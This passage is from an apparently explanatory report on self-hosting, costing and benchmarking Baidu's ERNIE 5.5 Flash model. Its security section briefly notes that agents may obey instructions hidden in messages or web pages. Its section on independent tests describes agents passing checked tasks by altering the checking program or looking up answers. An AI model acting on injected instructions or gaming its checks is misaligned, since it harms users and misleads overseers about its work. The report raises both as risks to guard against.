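If the MLA entries were twice as wide, a full window would take 15.6 GB, still far less than the 185 GB needed if all 43 layers used ordinary attention with eight sets of keys and values of 128 numbers each.

Suppose a company runs the FP8 version on a server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, each with 141 GB of memory. The company lets the engine use 90% of that memory and sets aside 5 GB per accelerator for intermediate results, which leaves about 122 GB on each. The number of users the server can handle at once depends heavily on how the engine divides the work.

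The usual method is tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across all eight accelerators. Each accelerator holds an eighth of the weights, or 36 GB, and runs eight of the 64 attention heads. But in MLA all the heads read the same compressed vector, so each accelerator needs a complete copy of every user's cache. A user with a full window therefore takes up eight times 8.39 GB, or about 67 GB, of the server's 976 GB of usable memory.

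Data-parallel attention avoids duplicating caches across accelerators by assigning each user to one accelerator, which computes all of that user's attention. The experts remain spread across the server. Each accelerator needs its own copy of the attention weights, which takes perhaps 9 GB more memory, but it only stores the caches of its own users.

| Users who fit on eight H200s | At 128K tokens each | At a million tokens each |
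|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 81 | 10 |
| Data-parallel attention | 584 | 72 |

With eight H100s, which have 80 GB each, the numbers for a million tokens fall to 3 and 16.

Most operators will find the model too slow before they run out of memory. SGLang's *Ernie4.5*, a guide to Baidu's previous generation of models, gives speeds for a much smaller ERNIE model, with 21 billion parameters, running on one AMD accelerator. A single user got about 245 tokens a second once the answer had started. With up to 100 requests at a time, the total rose to 3,792 tokens a second, but each user's speed fell to about 42.

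### How many accelerators

Tensor parallelism must split the model's 64 attention heads evenly across accelerators, so operators normally use 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them. The next table gives the smallest of these numbers that covers vLLM's memory budget.

| Accelerator | Memory | FP4 | FP8 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 183 GB | 2 | 2 | 4 |
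| Nvidia B300 | 275 GB | 1 | 2 | 4 |

These are minimums, and some leave little spare memory. For example, two B200s have 366 GB in total and the budget for FP8 is 347 GB, which leaves little room for long texts or many users.

Published advice for similar models supports the estimates. vLLM's *ERNIE 4.5 21B A3B PT* also covers Baidu's earlier 300-billion-parameter model, for which it recommends eight 80 GB accelerators in FP8 and sixteen in BF16. SGLang recommends the same numbers of H100s for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters.

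The FP4 version is less certain to run on older chips. H100s and H200s can't multiply 4-bit numbers directly, and SGLang supports the FP4 version of Qwen3.5 only on B200s and B300s. An engine can instead store the weights in 4 bits and expand them just before each multiplication. vLLM's *Ling 3.0 flash* describes doing this with another Chinese model, whose 4-bit version runs on a single H200. ERNIE may well work the same way, but it would be safer to test it on a rented machine before buying hardware.

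FP8 is the sensible first choice for most companies. Baidu trained the model partly in FP8, so this version should lose little quality, and it fits on a standard server with eight H100s. BF16 takes more memory, which is mainly worthwhile for further training.

### Starting the model in vLLM or SGLang

vLLM needs version 0.32.0 or later. For the Base, 智东西 also links to a Baidu plugin called vLLM-ERNIE and to a page on the model in SGLang's cookbook. A plugin lets a company add a new architecture without waiting for the engine's next release, so it may no longer be necessary with a recent vLLM. The model card is the place to check this, along with the minimum version of SGLang.

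An operator starts either engine with one command that names the model and sets the options. Both engines have general settings for the relevant choices.

| Purpose | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Split layers across accelerators | `--tensor-parallel-size` | `--tp` |
| Limit the context | `--max-model-len` | `--context-length` |
| Limit memory use | `--gpu-memory-utilization` | `--mem-fraction-static` |
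| Process long inputs in pieces | `--max-num-batched-tokens` | `--chunked-prefill-size` |
| Draft several tokens | `--speculative-config` | `--speculative-algorithm` |
| Recognise tool calls | `--tool-call-parser` | `--tool-call-parser` |
| Separate reasoning from the answer | `--reasoning-parser` | `--reasoning-parser` |

vLLM's *Ernie4.5 Text Model Usage Guide* shows how few of them a basic setup needs. Its command for the 300-billion-parameter model splits the layers eight ways, lets vLLM use 95% of the memory, and has the engine convert the weights to FP8 as it loads them. ERNIE 5.5 Flash doesn't need that conversion because Baidu supplies the FP8 files.

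A company whose longest documents have 100,000 tokens gains nothing from setting the context limit to a million. With a lower limit, one needlessly long request can't take up memory that several other users need.

ERNIE's own last layer drafts tokens, so the operator doesn't need a second model but still has to choose how many tokens to draft. Three is a reasonable start for a coding assistant with a few users, while a busy server may run faster with one or none. The engine must also support ECHO. An option meant for the attached modules of ERNIE 4.5 may not work.

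The two parsers matter when the model works as an agent. A model calls a tool by writing text in a format it learned in training, and the tool-call parser turns that text into a structured request that other software can carry out. With the wrong parser, the request appears in the answer as raw text and the job stops. The reasoning parser separates the model's reasoning from its final answer. In vLLM, the operator must also enable automatic tool choice with `--enable-auto-tool-choice`.

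### AMD, Kunlun and small machines

Nvidia hardware is the safest choice for now. There is no published recipe for running ERNIE 5.5 Flash on AMD accelerators, although SGLang tuned ERNIE 4.5 for three that have plenty of memory (192 to 288 GB each). The difficulties would probably be similar to those with GLM-5, a Z.ai model that also uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention. On AMD, SGLang runs GLM-5 with different attention routines and without drafting, and allows 20 minutes for the weights to load.

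Baidu clearly runs the model on its own Kunlun P800 chips and has worked on making it faster there. It is less clear whether outsiders can run it on these chips. vLLM Kunlun, Baidu's plugin for them, requires a P800, Ubuntu 20.04 and a matching version of vLLM. A copy of the plugin's documentation from April 2026 lists DeepSeek-V3.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the supported models. That copy predates the release of ERNIE 5.5 Flash by seven months, so later documentation may well list it.

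A chip's maker can add support for a model quickly when it wants to. According to Baidu Geek Talk's *How Baidu’s vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin Powered MiMo Flash V2 on Kunlun XPU*, Baidu's engineers adapted the 309-billion-parameter MiMo model to the company's Kunlun P800 chip in two days. One obstacle was that MiMo's two types of attention layer store keys and values of different sizes. ERNIE has the same problem and several unusual components, but Baidu's engineers know those components best, so a public Kunlun version seems likely.

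Hobbyists often make smaller versions of open models within days of a release. None is known for ERNIE 5.5 Flash, and Baidu's own FP4 files reduce the need for one. For comparison, *MiMo-V2.5-NVFP4 on 2x Spark Cluster*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes running a 4-bit version of MiMo-V2.5, a rival model with 310 billion parameters, with working drafting on two DGX Sparks, desktop machines with 128 GB of memory each.

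ERNIE's 167 GB would fit in the same 256 GB, but the model would run fairly slowly. If everything except the experts is in BF16, the machines have to read about 20 GB of weights for each token. Two Sparks can together read about 546 GB a second, so without drafting they couldn't exceed 27 tokens a second, which is fine for one patient user but much too slow for an office.

### When a rented server costs less than the API

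Rental prices vary widely between providers and countries. This comparison assumes a rent of 20 yuan per H200 per hour and nine input tokens for every output token. A server with eight H200s then costs 3,840 yuan a day, and one with four costs 1,920. Qianfan's full busy-hour prices are 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens, so a million tokens in this mix cost 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.60 yuan. Quiet hours and the launch discount each halve this price. Dividing the daily rent by the API price per million tokens gives the daily volume, in millions of tokens, at which renting a server and using the API cost the same.

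| API price | Per million tokens | Four H200s | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hours, full price | 2.60 yuan | 0.74 billion tokens a day | 1.48 billion |
| Busy hours discounted, or quiet hours at full price | 1.30 yuan | 1.48 billion | 2.95 billion |
| Quiet hours, discounted | 0.65 yuan | 2.95 billion | 5.91 billion |

The larger server breaks even at 1.48 billion tokens a day, or about 17,000 tokens a second around the clock. Eight H200s can probably handle that with inputs of moderate length. If all the work arrives in an eight-hour day, the server has to handle 51,000 tokens a second, which is much harder. Adding an engineer at 1,000 yuan a day would raise every figure in the last column by 26%.

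Agents change the break-even calculation because they resend the same text with each call. In a job with 170 tool calls, if the context grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, the average request contains 100,000 tokens and the job sends 17 million input tokens in total. If the model also writes 400 tokens per call, the job costs about 34.5 yuan at the full busy-hour price. At that price, eight H200s break even at about 110 jobs a day.

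The server doesn't have to process all 17 million tokens, because both engines can keep the cache between calls and process only the new text, around 200,000 tokens for the entire job. But many API providers also charge less for repeated text. If Qianfan charged a tenth of the normal price for it, the job would cost about 4.3 yuan and the break-even point would rise to roughly 890 jobs a day. A company that mainly wants to run agents should find out what Qianfan charges for cached input before renting hardware.

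For a small firm with a few dozen jobs a day, the API is cheaper in either case.

### What is likely to go wrong

**Running out of memory on long inputs.** If the allowed context is too long for the available cache, vLLM does not start, and its error message gives the number of tokens the cache could hold. If the server starts but several users then send long documents at once, vLLM pauses some requests, discards their caches and recomputes them later, so answers stop halfway for no visible reason. An accelerator can also run out of memory for intermediate results, which crashes the server. Processing inputs in smaller pieces helps with the crashes, and lowering the limit on simultaneous requests helps with both the crashes and the pauses.

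Some operators store the KV cache in FP8 to halve its size. SGLang warns that this can noticeably reduce Qwen3.5's accuracy on reasoning tasks, because the model's files lack the scaling factors needed to convert the cache properly. ERNIE's cache is already small, so halving it is rarely worth the risk to accuracy.

The first response to a long input is slow because the model has to read the whole input before it can write anything. For a million tokens, the weights alone require about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ operations. Eight H200s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take 9 seconds to do this, and attention could easily make the total time several times longer. Responses to follow-up questions about the same text start much sooner if the cache is still in memory.

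A server can also be slow just after it starts. In SGLang's single-user test of the small ERNIE 4.5 model, the median time to the first token was 37 milliseconds, but for one of the ten requests it was about 41 seconds. That was probably the first request, since engines often compile some of their routines on first use. Sending a few test requests before opening the service to users avoids this delay.

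**Quality lost to 4-bit weights.** Apart from the sign, MXFP4 can represent only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each multiplied by a shared scale. A weight of 5 has to become 4 or 6, an error of 20%. Many such errors cancel out, and a model can learn to tolerate them if its developer simulates the rounding during training. Baidu hasn't published scores for each format, so it's unclear how much quality the FP4 version loses.

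The loss is more likely to show in long jobs than in a short chat. During a long job, the model may mistype a file name, break the format of a tool call or repeat itself. The best check is to run 50 or 100 of one's own tasks in both FP8 and FP4 and count how many succeed in each.

ERNIE's compressed attention, head mixing, several routers and modified output step all need their own code. An engine without that code usually stops with an unrecognised-architecture error, which is harmless. A small mistake in how an engine implements one component is worse, because the model still runs and writes fluently but gives less accurate answers. On an unusual chip, the engine may also replace a missing fast routine with one that is correct but many times slower.

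An operator can check a local setup by sending the same harmless test questions to both it and Baidu's Qianfan API. Individual answers will differ, but a clear gap in the success rate points to a fault in the local setup.

### Privacy and security

Self-hosting keeps prompts and answers away from Baidu, but copies still accumulate on the operator's own systems. The inference engine and the applications that use it may log requests, and an agent's tools leave files behind. The operator has to decide who can read these logs and files and when to delete them. vLLM also sends its developers anonymous usage statistics unless the operator turns them off. These describe the hardware and the type of model and don't include prompts, but some operators, such as banks, may want to block them anyway.

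A new server may accept requests from anyone who can reach it. SGLang's sample program for ERNIE 4.5 connects with the word "EMPTY" in place of an access key. This is fine on a developer's own machine, but on the open internet, strangers could run their own jobs on the server at the owner's expense. Operators need to set a key, encrypt connections and put the server behind a firewall. If the model is spread over several machines, they also need to be connected by a private network, because vLLM doesn't secure the traffic between them by default.

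Some models ship with Python code that the engine runs if the operator enables an option called `trust_remote_code`. Enabling it gives the code's author the same access to the server as the engine has. It is best to leave the option off if the engine already supports the model, and otherwise to read the code first and pin the exact version. The engine also needs regular security updates.

The greatest risk is that an agent obeys instructions hidden in a message or web page, and running the model on one's own hardware does not prevent this. Each agent should work in an isolated environment with access only to the files its task requires, and a person should approve payments, deletions and messages to people outside the company. Customers of Baidu's API have to take the same precautions with the tools they connect to the model.

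## How the model scores, and who measured it

Most of the published evidence on how well the Preview works comes from Baidu. By Baidu's figures, the model is roughly level with the latest open models from Tencent and DeepSeek and clearly ahead of two from Z.ai. The main outside evidence is a public vote on web pages built by AI models, in which the Preview also did well.

### Baidu's comparison with four rivals

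Local Model Watch picked the 13 tests it considers most important from the 20 in Baidu's model card. It also left out some rival models, preferring to keep those with open weights. News reports on the release don't list the other seven tests and tend to name only Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench. The Preview came first on both.

One of the 13 is AA-LCR, the long-context test on which the five models are practically level. The other twelve are as follows.

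| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish jobs by typing commands into a computer's terminal, such as repairing a program or setting up a server |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Carry out software engineering tasks |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Build a complete code project from a written description |
| CookieBench | Write code as an agent |
| AutomationBench | Automate business routines that involve several applications |
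| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Do assignments typical of junior bankers, consultants and lawyers |
| SpreadsheetBench V2 | Edit and analyse spreadsheets |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Answer questions from a large collection of documents |
| SkillsBench 1.1 | Do specialised jobs with the help of "skills" (packaged instructions) |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Complete jobs that need several software tools |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web |
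| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Answer expert-level exam questions, here without tools |

In the next table, all scores are out of 100 and higher is better.

| Test | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | Hy4 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.5 | 42.3 / 40.9* | 44.4 / 42.4* | 41.8 / 38.8* | 35.8 / 37.9* |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
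| NL2Repo-Bench | 64.8 | 68.1 / 62.7* | 65.8* | 58.0 / 58.8* | 56.3 / 57.5* |
| CookieBench | 88.2 | 87.9* | 88.8* | 80.4* | 76.9* |
| AutomationBench | 61.9 | 60.5 / 57.2* | 56.2 / 55.2* | 48.2 / 50.7* | 48.8 / 48.7* |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 64.2 | 69.8 / 43.9* | 77.6 / 75.0* | 56.6 / 59.2* | 52.8 / 52.9* |
| SpreadsheetBench V2 | 36.4 | 34.7* | 34.5* | 32.7* | 31.5* |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | 67.9 | 63.4* | 63.8* | 59.3* | 64.4* |
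| SkillsBench 1.1 (text only) | 73.5 | 67.5* | 77.4* | 62.0* | 65.4* |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 75.0 | 71.2* | 73.1* | 73.0 / 72.2* | 78.5 / 76.8* |
| BrowseComp | 87.4 | 80.3* | 91.8* | 77.8* | 74.6* |
| HLE (without tools) | 46.4† | 44.0† | 46.7*† | 42.0† | 39.9 |

The Preview beats all four rivals on Terminal-Bench, AutomationBench, SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA. On the other nine tests, including AA-LCR, at least one rival beats it. Going by the first number in each cell, Hy4 beats the Preview on eight of the 13 tests, DeepSeek's model beats it on four, and each of the GLM models beats it on one.

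Hy4 averages 67.3 across all 13 tests, the Preview 66.3 and DeepSeek's model 65.3, followed by GLM-5.3 at 59.9 and GLM-5.3-Flash at 58.9. These averages are crude because the tests are so different, and including the seven missing tests could easily change the order of the top three.

The Preview's four wins are narrow, with leads of 1.4 to 3.5 points over the runner-up. On Terminal-Bench it leads Hy4 by 2.1 points, which would be about two tasks if the test has 89, as version 2.0 did. A difference that small could easily be luck.

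The Preview trails by much more on some benchmarks. Hy4 leads it by 13.4 points on APEX-Agents and by 4.4 on BrowseComp, and DeepSeek's model leads it by 5.8 on DeepSWE. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so chance alone typically moves a score near 90 by only about one point. Hy4 therefore looks like the better choice for web research and long assignments in finance or law, even though Baidu trained the Preview specifically for knowledge work. The Preview seems at least as good as Hy4 for spreadsheets and questions about documents.

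### Two scores for the same model

As in the AA-LCR results, scores with an asterisk are almost certainly Baidu's own measurements of its rivals, and scores without one are the developers' own. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash is listed at 63.4 on DeepSWE without an asterisk. The same number appears in Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results*, a proposal to copy the scores on Z.ai's model card into a standard file.

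The daggers on the HLE scores probably mark results on the text-only questions. The full exam includes some questions with images, and the Preview accepts only text. GLM-5.3-Flash's 39.9 has no dagger, so it may be for a slightly different set of questions.

Across the 13 tests, 19 of Baidu's scores for rival models can be compared with a score from another source. The two scores are within 3 points in 16 of the 19 pairs. Baidu's score is lower in 13 pairs and higher in six. The differences almost cancel out over the 11 pairs for the two GLM models, so Baidu doesn't seem to have put rivals at a general disadvantage.

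DeepSeek's model is the exception, as Baidu's score for it is lower than DeepSeek's own in all five pairs. These include the three largest gaps overall. The largest by far is on APEX-Agents, where DeepSeek reports 69.8 and Baidu measured 43.9.

The weights are presumably the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the test setup. Testing an agent requires a harness, a program that gives the model its task, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. The tester also decides how many steps the model may take, how long it may reason, how much text it may keep in its context and whether it may try again after a failed call.

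Baidu's harness for APEX-Agents worked well enough with the other three rivals, whose scores came within 3 points of those their developers reported. The most likely explanation is therefore a problem specific to DeepSeek's model, such as an unsuitable tool-call format or reasoning setting. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have used a harness that was unusually favourable to its model.

The Preview is third on APEX-Agents and 5.6 points behind DeepSeek's model with DeepSeek's number, but second and 20.3 points ahead with Baidu's. Using Baidu's numbers throughout increases the Preview's average lead over DeepSeek's model from 1.0 to 3.9 points, and APEX-Agents accounts for about two-thirds of the increase.

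It is usually better to compare the scores developers report for their own models, since Baidu and DeepSeek each know how to get the best from their own. Baidu's 43.9 is still a useful warning that a company switching models without adjusting its software may get much worse results than the published scores suggest.

The Preview's wins on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench are more convincing because it beats the scores its rivals reported for themselves. For SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA, the table has only Baidu's measurements of the rivals.

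Scores are also hard to compare across versions of a test. GLM-5.3-Flash scores 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Hugging Face, but it scores 35.8 on version 4.0, which is evidently much harder. The Preview's 46.5 on version 4.0 is therefore a good score. On HLE, Hugging Face lists 55.3 for GLM-5.3-Flash, against 39.9 in Baidu's table. The higher score probably comes from a run with tools, such as web search.

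### The Base against other base models

Base models need different tests because they only continue text. Testers usually put a few solved examples before each question and let the model continue, or check which of several answers it gives the highest probability. Subtracting the Base's scores from the Preview's therefore doesn't measure how much post-training helped.

The Base model scored higher than other base models of its size in Baidu's own tests, according to 智东西, whose headline calls it the "state of the art" in that class. Few companies publish base models this large, so the claim rests on a small number of comparisons. The closest model in size is DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, and no outside comparison of the two is known.

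High scores before fine-tuning don't guarantee a good assistant later. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with small models, one version of ECHO scored lower than another before fine-tuning but higher afterwards. A developer choosing between two base models would learn more by giving both the same further training and comparing the results.

### Votes on Code Arena

Code Arena's WebDev ranking is based on votes by ordinary users rather than a fixed set of questions. A user describes a web page or small application, two models each build it, and the user votes for the better result before learning which models made them.

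The Preview had 1668 points in the latest ranking at the time of its November launch, according to *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), 钛媒体's article about its own trial of the model. It ranked second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max and one other. At least two of those three must be closed, since only one open model ranked higher.

The points are an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is:

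1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes between them. A model with a 10-point lead should win about 51%, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. Arena, the company that runs the ranking, adjusts the ratings to fit the results after each set of votes. A win over a highly rated model counts for more than a win over a weak one.

*AI大模型周榜* (September 2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that the ratings reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. It treats differences within the margin of error as ties and advises against comparing scores between Arena's different rankings. In that week's general ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a margin of error of ±5 points after 27,189 votes. The reports on the Preview don't give its margin of error or number of votes. It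 had probably received far fewer votes because it was new, so its exact place is less certain than its score suggests.

Voters can easily see whether a page looks good and its buttons work, but few will read the code or check whether it is secure. Baidu put particular effort into user interfaces, according to 钛媒体, so this ranking probably shows the Preview at its best. Its third place on DeepSWE is a better guide to how well it would do ordinary software work.

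Developers can also let Arena test unreleased models. In 2025, researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, which made it possible to publish only the best result. Nothing suggests that Baidu did this. But the Preview had a score by 12 November, the day after its API opened, so Arena's users had probably been voting on it before the release.

When Baidu published the weights on 24 November, 紫牛新闻 reported the same score and rankings as 钛媒体 had twelve days earlier. The two reports are almost identically worded and probably draw on Baidu's publicity material, so they don't show that the score was unchanged. Arena updates its rankings every week, and the Preview's position may have changed since.

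### The distance to the best closed models

The WebDev ranking also allows a rough comparison with the leading closed models, because they are ranked by the same vote. According to IT之家's summary of 3 August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the front-end ranking with 1705 points. Kimi K3 was second with 1676, and Qwen3.8-Max was fourth with 1668, the same score the Preview had in November.

The Preview scores 37 points below Claude Opus 5. By the Elo formula, voters would choose the Preview's page over Claude's about 45% of the time, which is very good for a model that uses 14 billion parameters per token and that anyone can download.

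The Preview probably trailed the best closed model in November by more than the estimated 37 points. The two scores are from different months, and ratings shift as new models join. Closed models also improved in the meantime, and Anthropic had already added Claude Fable 5.1 to the general ranking by early September.

Votes also tend to make strong models look similar. In Arena's general ranking in early September, the top ten were within about 15 points of each other. When a request is easy enough that both models do it well, voters choose by taste, and a model's ability to solve much harder problems doesn't affect the vote. Terminal-Bench 4.0 or DeepSWE would better measure how much models differ on difficult work, as long as one tester ran all the models the same way.

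### A hands-on trial

钛媒体 tried the Preview on several jobs the day after its API opened, and its article is favourable throughout.

| Job | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Web page with a six-question friendship quiz | 2 minutes 17 seconds |
| 3D version of the board game gomoku | Under 2 minutes |
| Business game in the style of Monopoly | Nearly 20 minutes |
| 15-second video on the history of Western art | 40 minutes |
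| 32-page report on the memory-chip industry | Under 5 minutes |

The prompt for the friendship quiz had fewer than 200 Chinese characters and specified scores on three personality dimensions, a result card and a button for copying the text. The model's design was a grid layout in muted colours that looked like an old paper file. 钛媒体 was impressed by the design and by how smoothly the page worked. The job used about 46,000 tokens at nearly 340 a second, though the total may include text the model read as well as text it wrote.

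钛媒体 found the gomoku game attractive too, but said different models now produce similar results for small games like this. The business game was a harder test, and the result was easy to learn and fairly complete.

The videos are the most surprising result, because the Preview is a text-only model. It made them by writing code that drew and assembled the pictures without an external image library. 钛媒体 praised the scripts and the consistency of characters and scenes, but thought complex movements and long shots could be better.

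The industry report is harder to judge because a convincing mistake about chip prices is much easier to miss than a broken button. Writing 32 pages in five minutes is useful only if the figures are right, and checking them could take an analyst most of a day.

The trial shows that the Preview can produce presentable work from short instructions. The trial is less useful for choosing between models, because 钛媒体 says the Preview was faster than other leading Chinese models at the quiz and gomoku tasks but doesn't name those models or give their times.

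### The FreeCAD and Blender demonstrations

Baidu has also published demonstrations of 3D work, and TechNode describes two of them. In the first, the Preview used architectural references to write scripts for FreeCAD, a free technical design program, and the scripts built a 3D model of the building.

The result was editable, which makes it much more useful than a picture. An architect can change a wall's position, length or thickness in a CAD model, whereas a picture shows the wall only as a patch of colour. The CAD model's measurements also make its accuracy fairly easy to check. A text-only language model can't visually check whether a roof is in the right place, but it can have a script calculate the roof's position and compare it with the tops of the walls.

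In the other demonstration, the Preview used Blender to plan a short film. It placed simple shapes for the scenery and characters and set the camera's movements. A separate video model then turned this rough version into the final footage, so the lighting, textures and faces in the finished film mostly show the video model's ability. The Blender scene is better evidence of the Preview's ability, because it shows whether objects are in sensible places and whether the camera follows the action.

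A demonstration proves that a model has succeeded at a task at least once. A single success is informative when the task is new or surprising, as building an editable 3D model from text commands would have been a few years ago, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds one time in five, a company has a 67% chance of filming at least one success in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten. In its account, TechNode doesn't mention how many attempts Baidu made or whether anyone corrected the model along the way.

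An architect could learn much more by choosing 20 buildings with known dimensions, giving the model the same kind of references for each, and counting how many of the resulting FreeCAD files open without errors and have every wall within a few centimetres of its real position. Few of the tests in Baidu's table seem to measure anything like this, although Baidu promotes 3D modelling as one of the model's main uses.

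### Independent tests

No independent run of Baidu's main tests on the Preview is known. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-LCR, would be well placed to do one. Its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the company's own version of AutomationBench, according to its *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析*. An index result for the Preview would check two of its four wins by testing it under the same conditions as its rivals.

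That page has no index score for ERNIE 5.0, which it lists as having no publicly available API. The new model is much easier to test, since anyone can use it through Qianfan or download the weights. Coverage of the release includes no results from Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI, a research group that also evaluates models, and no reports of outside developers trying to repeat Baidu's measurements. Some testers may be waiting for the final version. Sun Tianxiang, who heads Baidu's foundation-model research, said at the November conference that the team was working to drop "Preview" from the name as soon as possible, according to 钛媒体.

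There are also no known tests of how often the Preview cheats. An agent can sometimes pass an automatically checked task without doing the work, for instance by changing the checking program or finding the answer online. This counts as a success in the score unless someone reads the records. Training on millions of automatically checked tasks can encourage such shortcuts if the checks have weaknesses. A company that wants to use the Preview for coding should therefore read the records of some successful runs as well as the failures.

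## Baidu's moves between closed and open models

Baidu kept its main language models closed until June 2025. It then opened one generation, kept the next one closed, and opened a smaller model from the generation after that.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ernie Bot | – | Closed |
| 30 June 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 (ten models) | 0.3 to 424 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |
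| November 2025 | ERNIE 5.0, first as a preview | About 2.4 trillion | Closed |
| May 2026 | ERNIE 5.1 | – | Closed |
| During 2026 | ERNIE-Image, an image generator | – | Open |
| 5 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 280 billion | Open, Baidu's own licence |
| 24 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 280 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |

Ernie Bot was Baidu's answer to ChatGPT, and people could use the model behind it only through Baidu. Baidu also launched ERNIE 4.5 as a closed product, on 16 March 2025, but published the weights 106 days later. The ten open models came in five sizes, each with a base version and a post-trained one. TechNode reported that the larger ones used 47 billion or 3 billion parameters per token, while the smallest had 0.3 billion in total, few enough to run on a phone.

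Baidu published a technical report for ERNIE 5.0 but not its weights, and it kept ERNIE 5.1 closed too. When ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base came out, Baidu's Hugging Face page had five collections of models: ERNIE 5.5 Flash, ERNIE 4.5, ERNIE-Image, Qianfan-VL (which handles images and text) and Unlimited-OCR (which reads text in images). Baidu therefore kept releasing some open models, but for about a year these did not include its best language models.

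### What Robin Li said in 2024

Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, made his best-known case against open models in an internal speech on 11 April 2024. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says* (Liu, 2024) gives this date and reports Li's view that open models have "minimal" significance. TechNode (2024) described the same remarks as an internal memo and translated them more harshly, as saying that open models "make little sense".

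The Chinese headline in Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed* is 大模型开源意义不大, which roughly means "there isn't much point in open-sourcing large models." (Li Yanhong is Robin Li's Chinese name.) Li's main claim was that open-sourcing would achieve little, whereas "make little sense" suggests he thought the idea was illogical.

Li used stronger language that July. Zhang (2025), writing for 钛媒体's English site, quotes him as calling open models an "intellectual tax". The Chinese phrase is almost certainly 智商税, or "IQ tax", slang for money that people waste because they don't know any better. Zhang adds that Li acknowledged the educational value of open models. Li was still criticising their efficiency in September 2024, according to *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* (Sun, 2024).

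ChinaTechNews wrote in November 2026 that Li had "repeatedly" used the phrase "wealth trap" to describe open-source AI, but it gave neither a date nor the Chinese words. The phrase may be a mistranslation of "IQ tax". Without a dated original, it is best not to quote it as Li's.

### The commercial case for closed models

Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* gives the fullest English account of the April speech. Li told staff that Baidu had argued intensely about whether to open its model when Ernie Bot came out. The company decided against it because others were sure to release open models anyway. By 2024 developers could choose among Llama, Mistral and several Chinese models, including Alibaba's. Another open model would have made little difference, and Baidu would have had to maintain it alongside the version it sold.

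Li also doubted that outsiders would improve an open model. Linux gets better partly because programmers can read its code, find faults and send in fixes. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, since even the developer doesn't know why training produced those particular numbers. Li pointed out that Meta had invited contributions to Llama but still did most of the development itself.

Li's central argument was that a closed model brings in revenue, which pays for the computing power and researchers needed to build the next one. A company that gave its model away would eventually fall behind unless it had another source of income. Li added that closed models were cheaper and faster to run than open ones of equal ability, and that the best small models were distilled from large ones, or trained on their outputs. A company with a strong closed model would therefore have an advantage in small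 models too.

This was a reasonable position for Baidu in April 2024. Customers had a reason to pay for ERNIE if they couldn't download anything as good, and publishing the weights would have removed that reason. Li's prediction that the most capable models would remain closed has also held up, although open models have come close in some areas.

His comparison with Linux was right about weights but overlooked published methods, which Baidu could benefit from without anyone editing ERNIE's weights. ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses Multi-head Latent Attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, both of which DeepSeek described publicly and used in open models. The Muon optimizer and the latent design of the expert layers also came from outside Baidu.

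The argument about running costs has held up worst. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how much computation it needs. Yicai Global's *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* reports a better version of Li's argument, that open models needed more parameters to match closed ones and were therefore more expensive to run. But that was a claim about the models available at the time, and Baidu's own release is now a counterexample. ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses 14 billion parameters per token, less than a third as many as the largest ERNIE 4.5 models.

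A closed model can still be cheaper for customers than an open one. According to Zhang, in April 2025 Baidu priced its closed X1 Turbo at a quarter of what DeepSeek charged for its open R1 model. But the price reflects what a company is willing to charge as well as what the model costs to run.

Some people in the Chinese industry disagreed with Li from the start. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the security company 360, said in April 2024 that it was "nonsense" to call open models inferior. Caixin Global (2024) reports that many people took this as a reply to Li.

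### A "strategic reversal"?

Baidu changed its policy in February 2025, ten months after Li's speech. DeepSeek had released R1 in January, and the model quickly became famous around the world. On 14 February Baidu announced that it would open ERNIE 4.5 from 30 June. Four days later Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models can greatly increase adoption, because people try them out of curiosity.

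In November 2026, ChinaTechNews called the release of the ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base a "strategic reversal". That is a fair description of how Li's views have changed since 2024, but the reversal had begun 21 months earlier. The same article mentions that Baidu had started revising its position with ERNIE 4.5.

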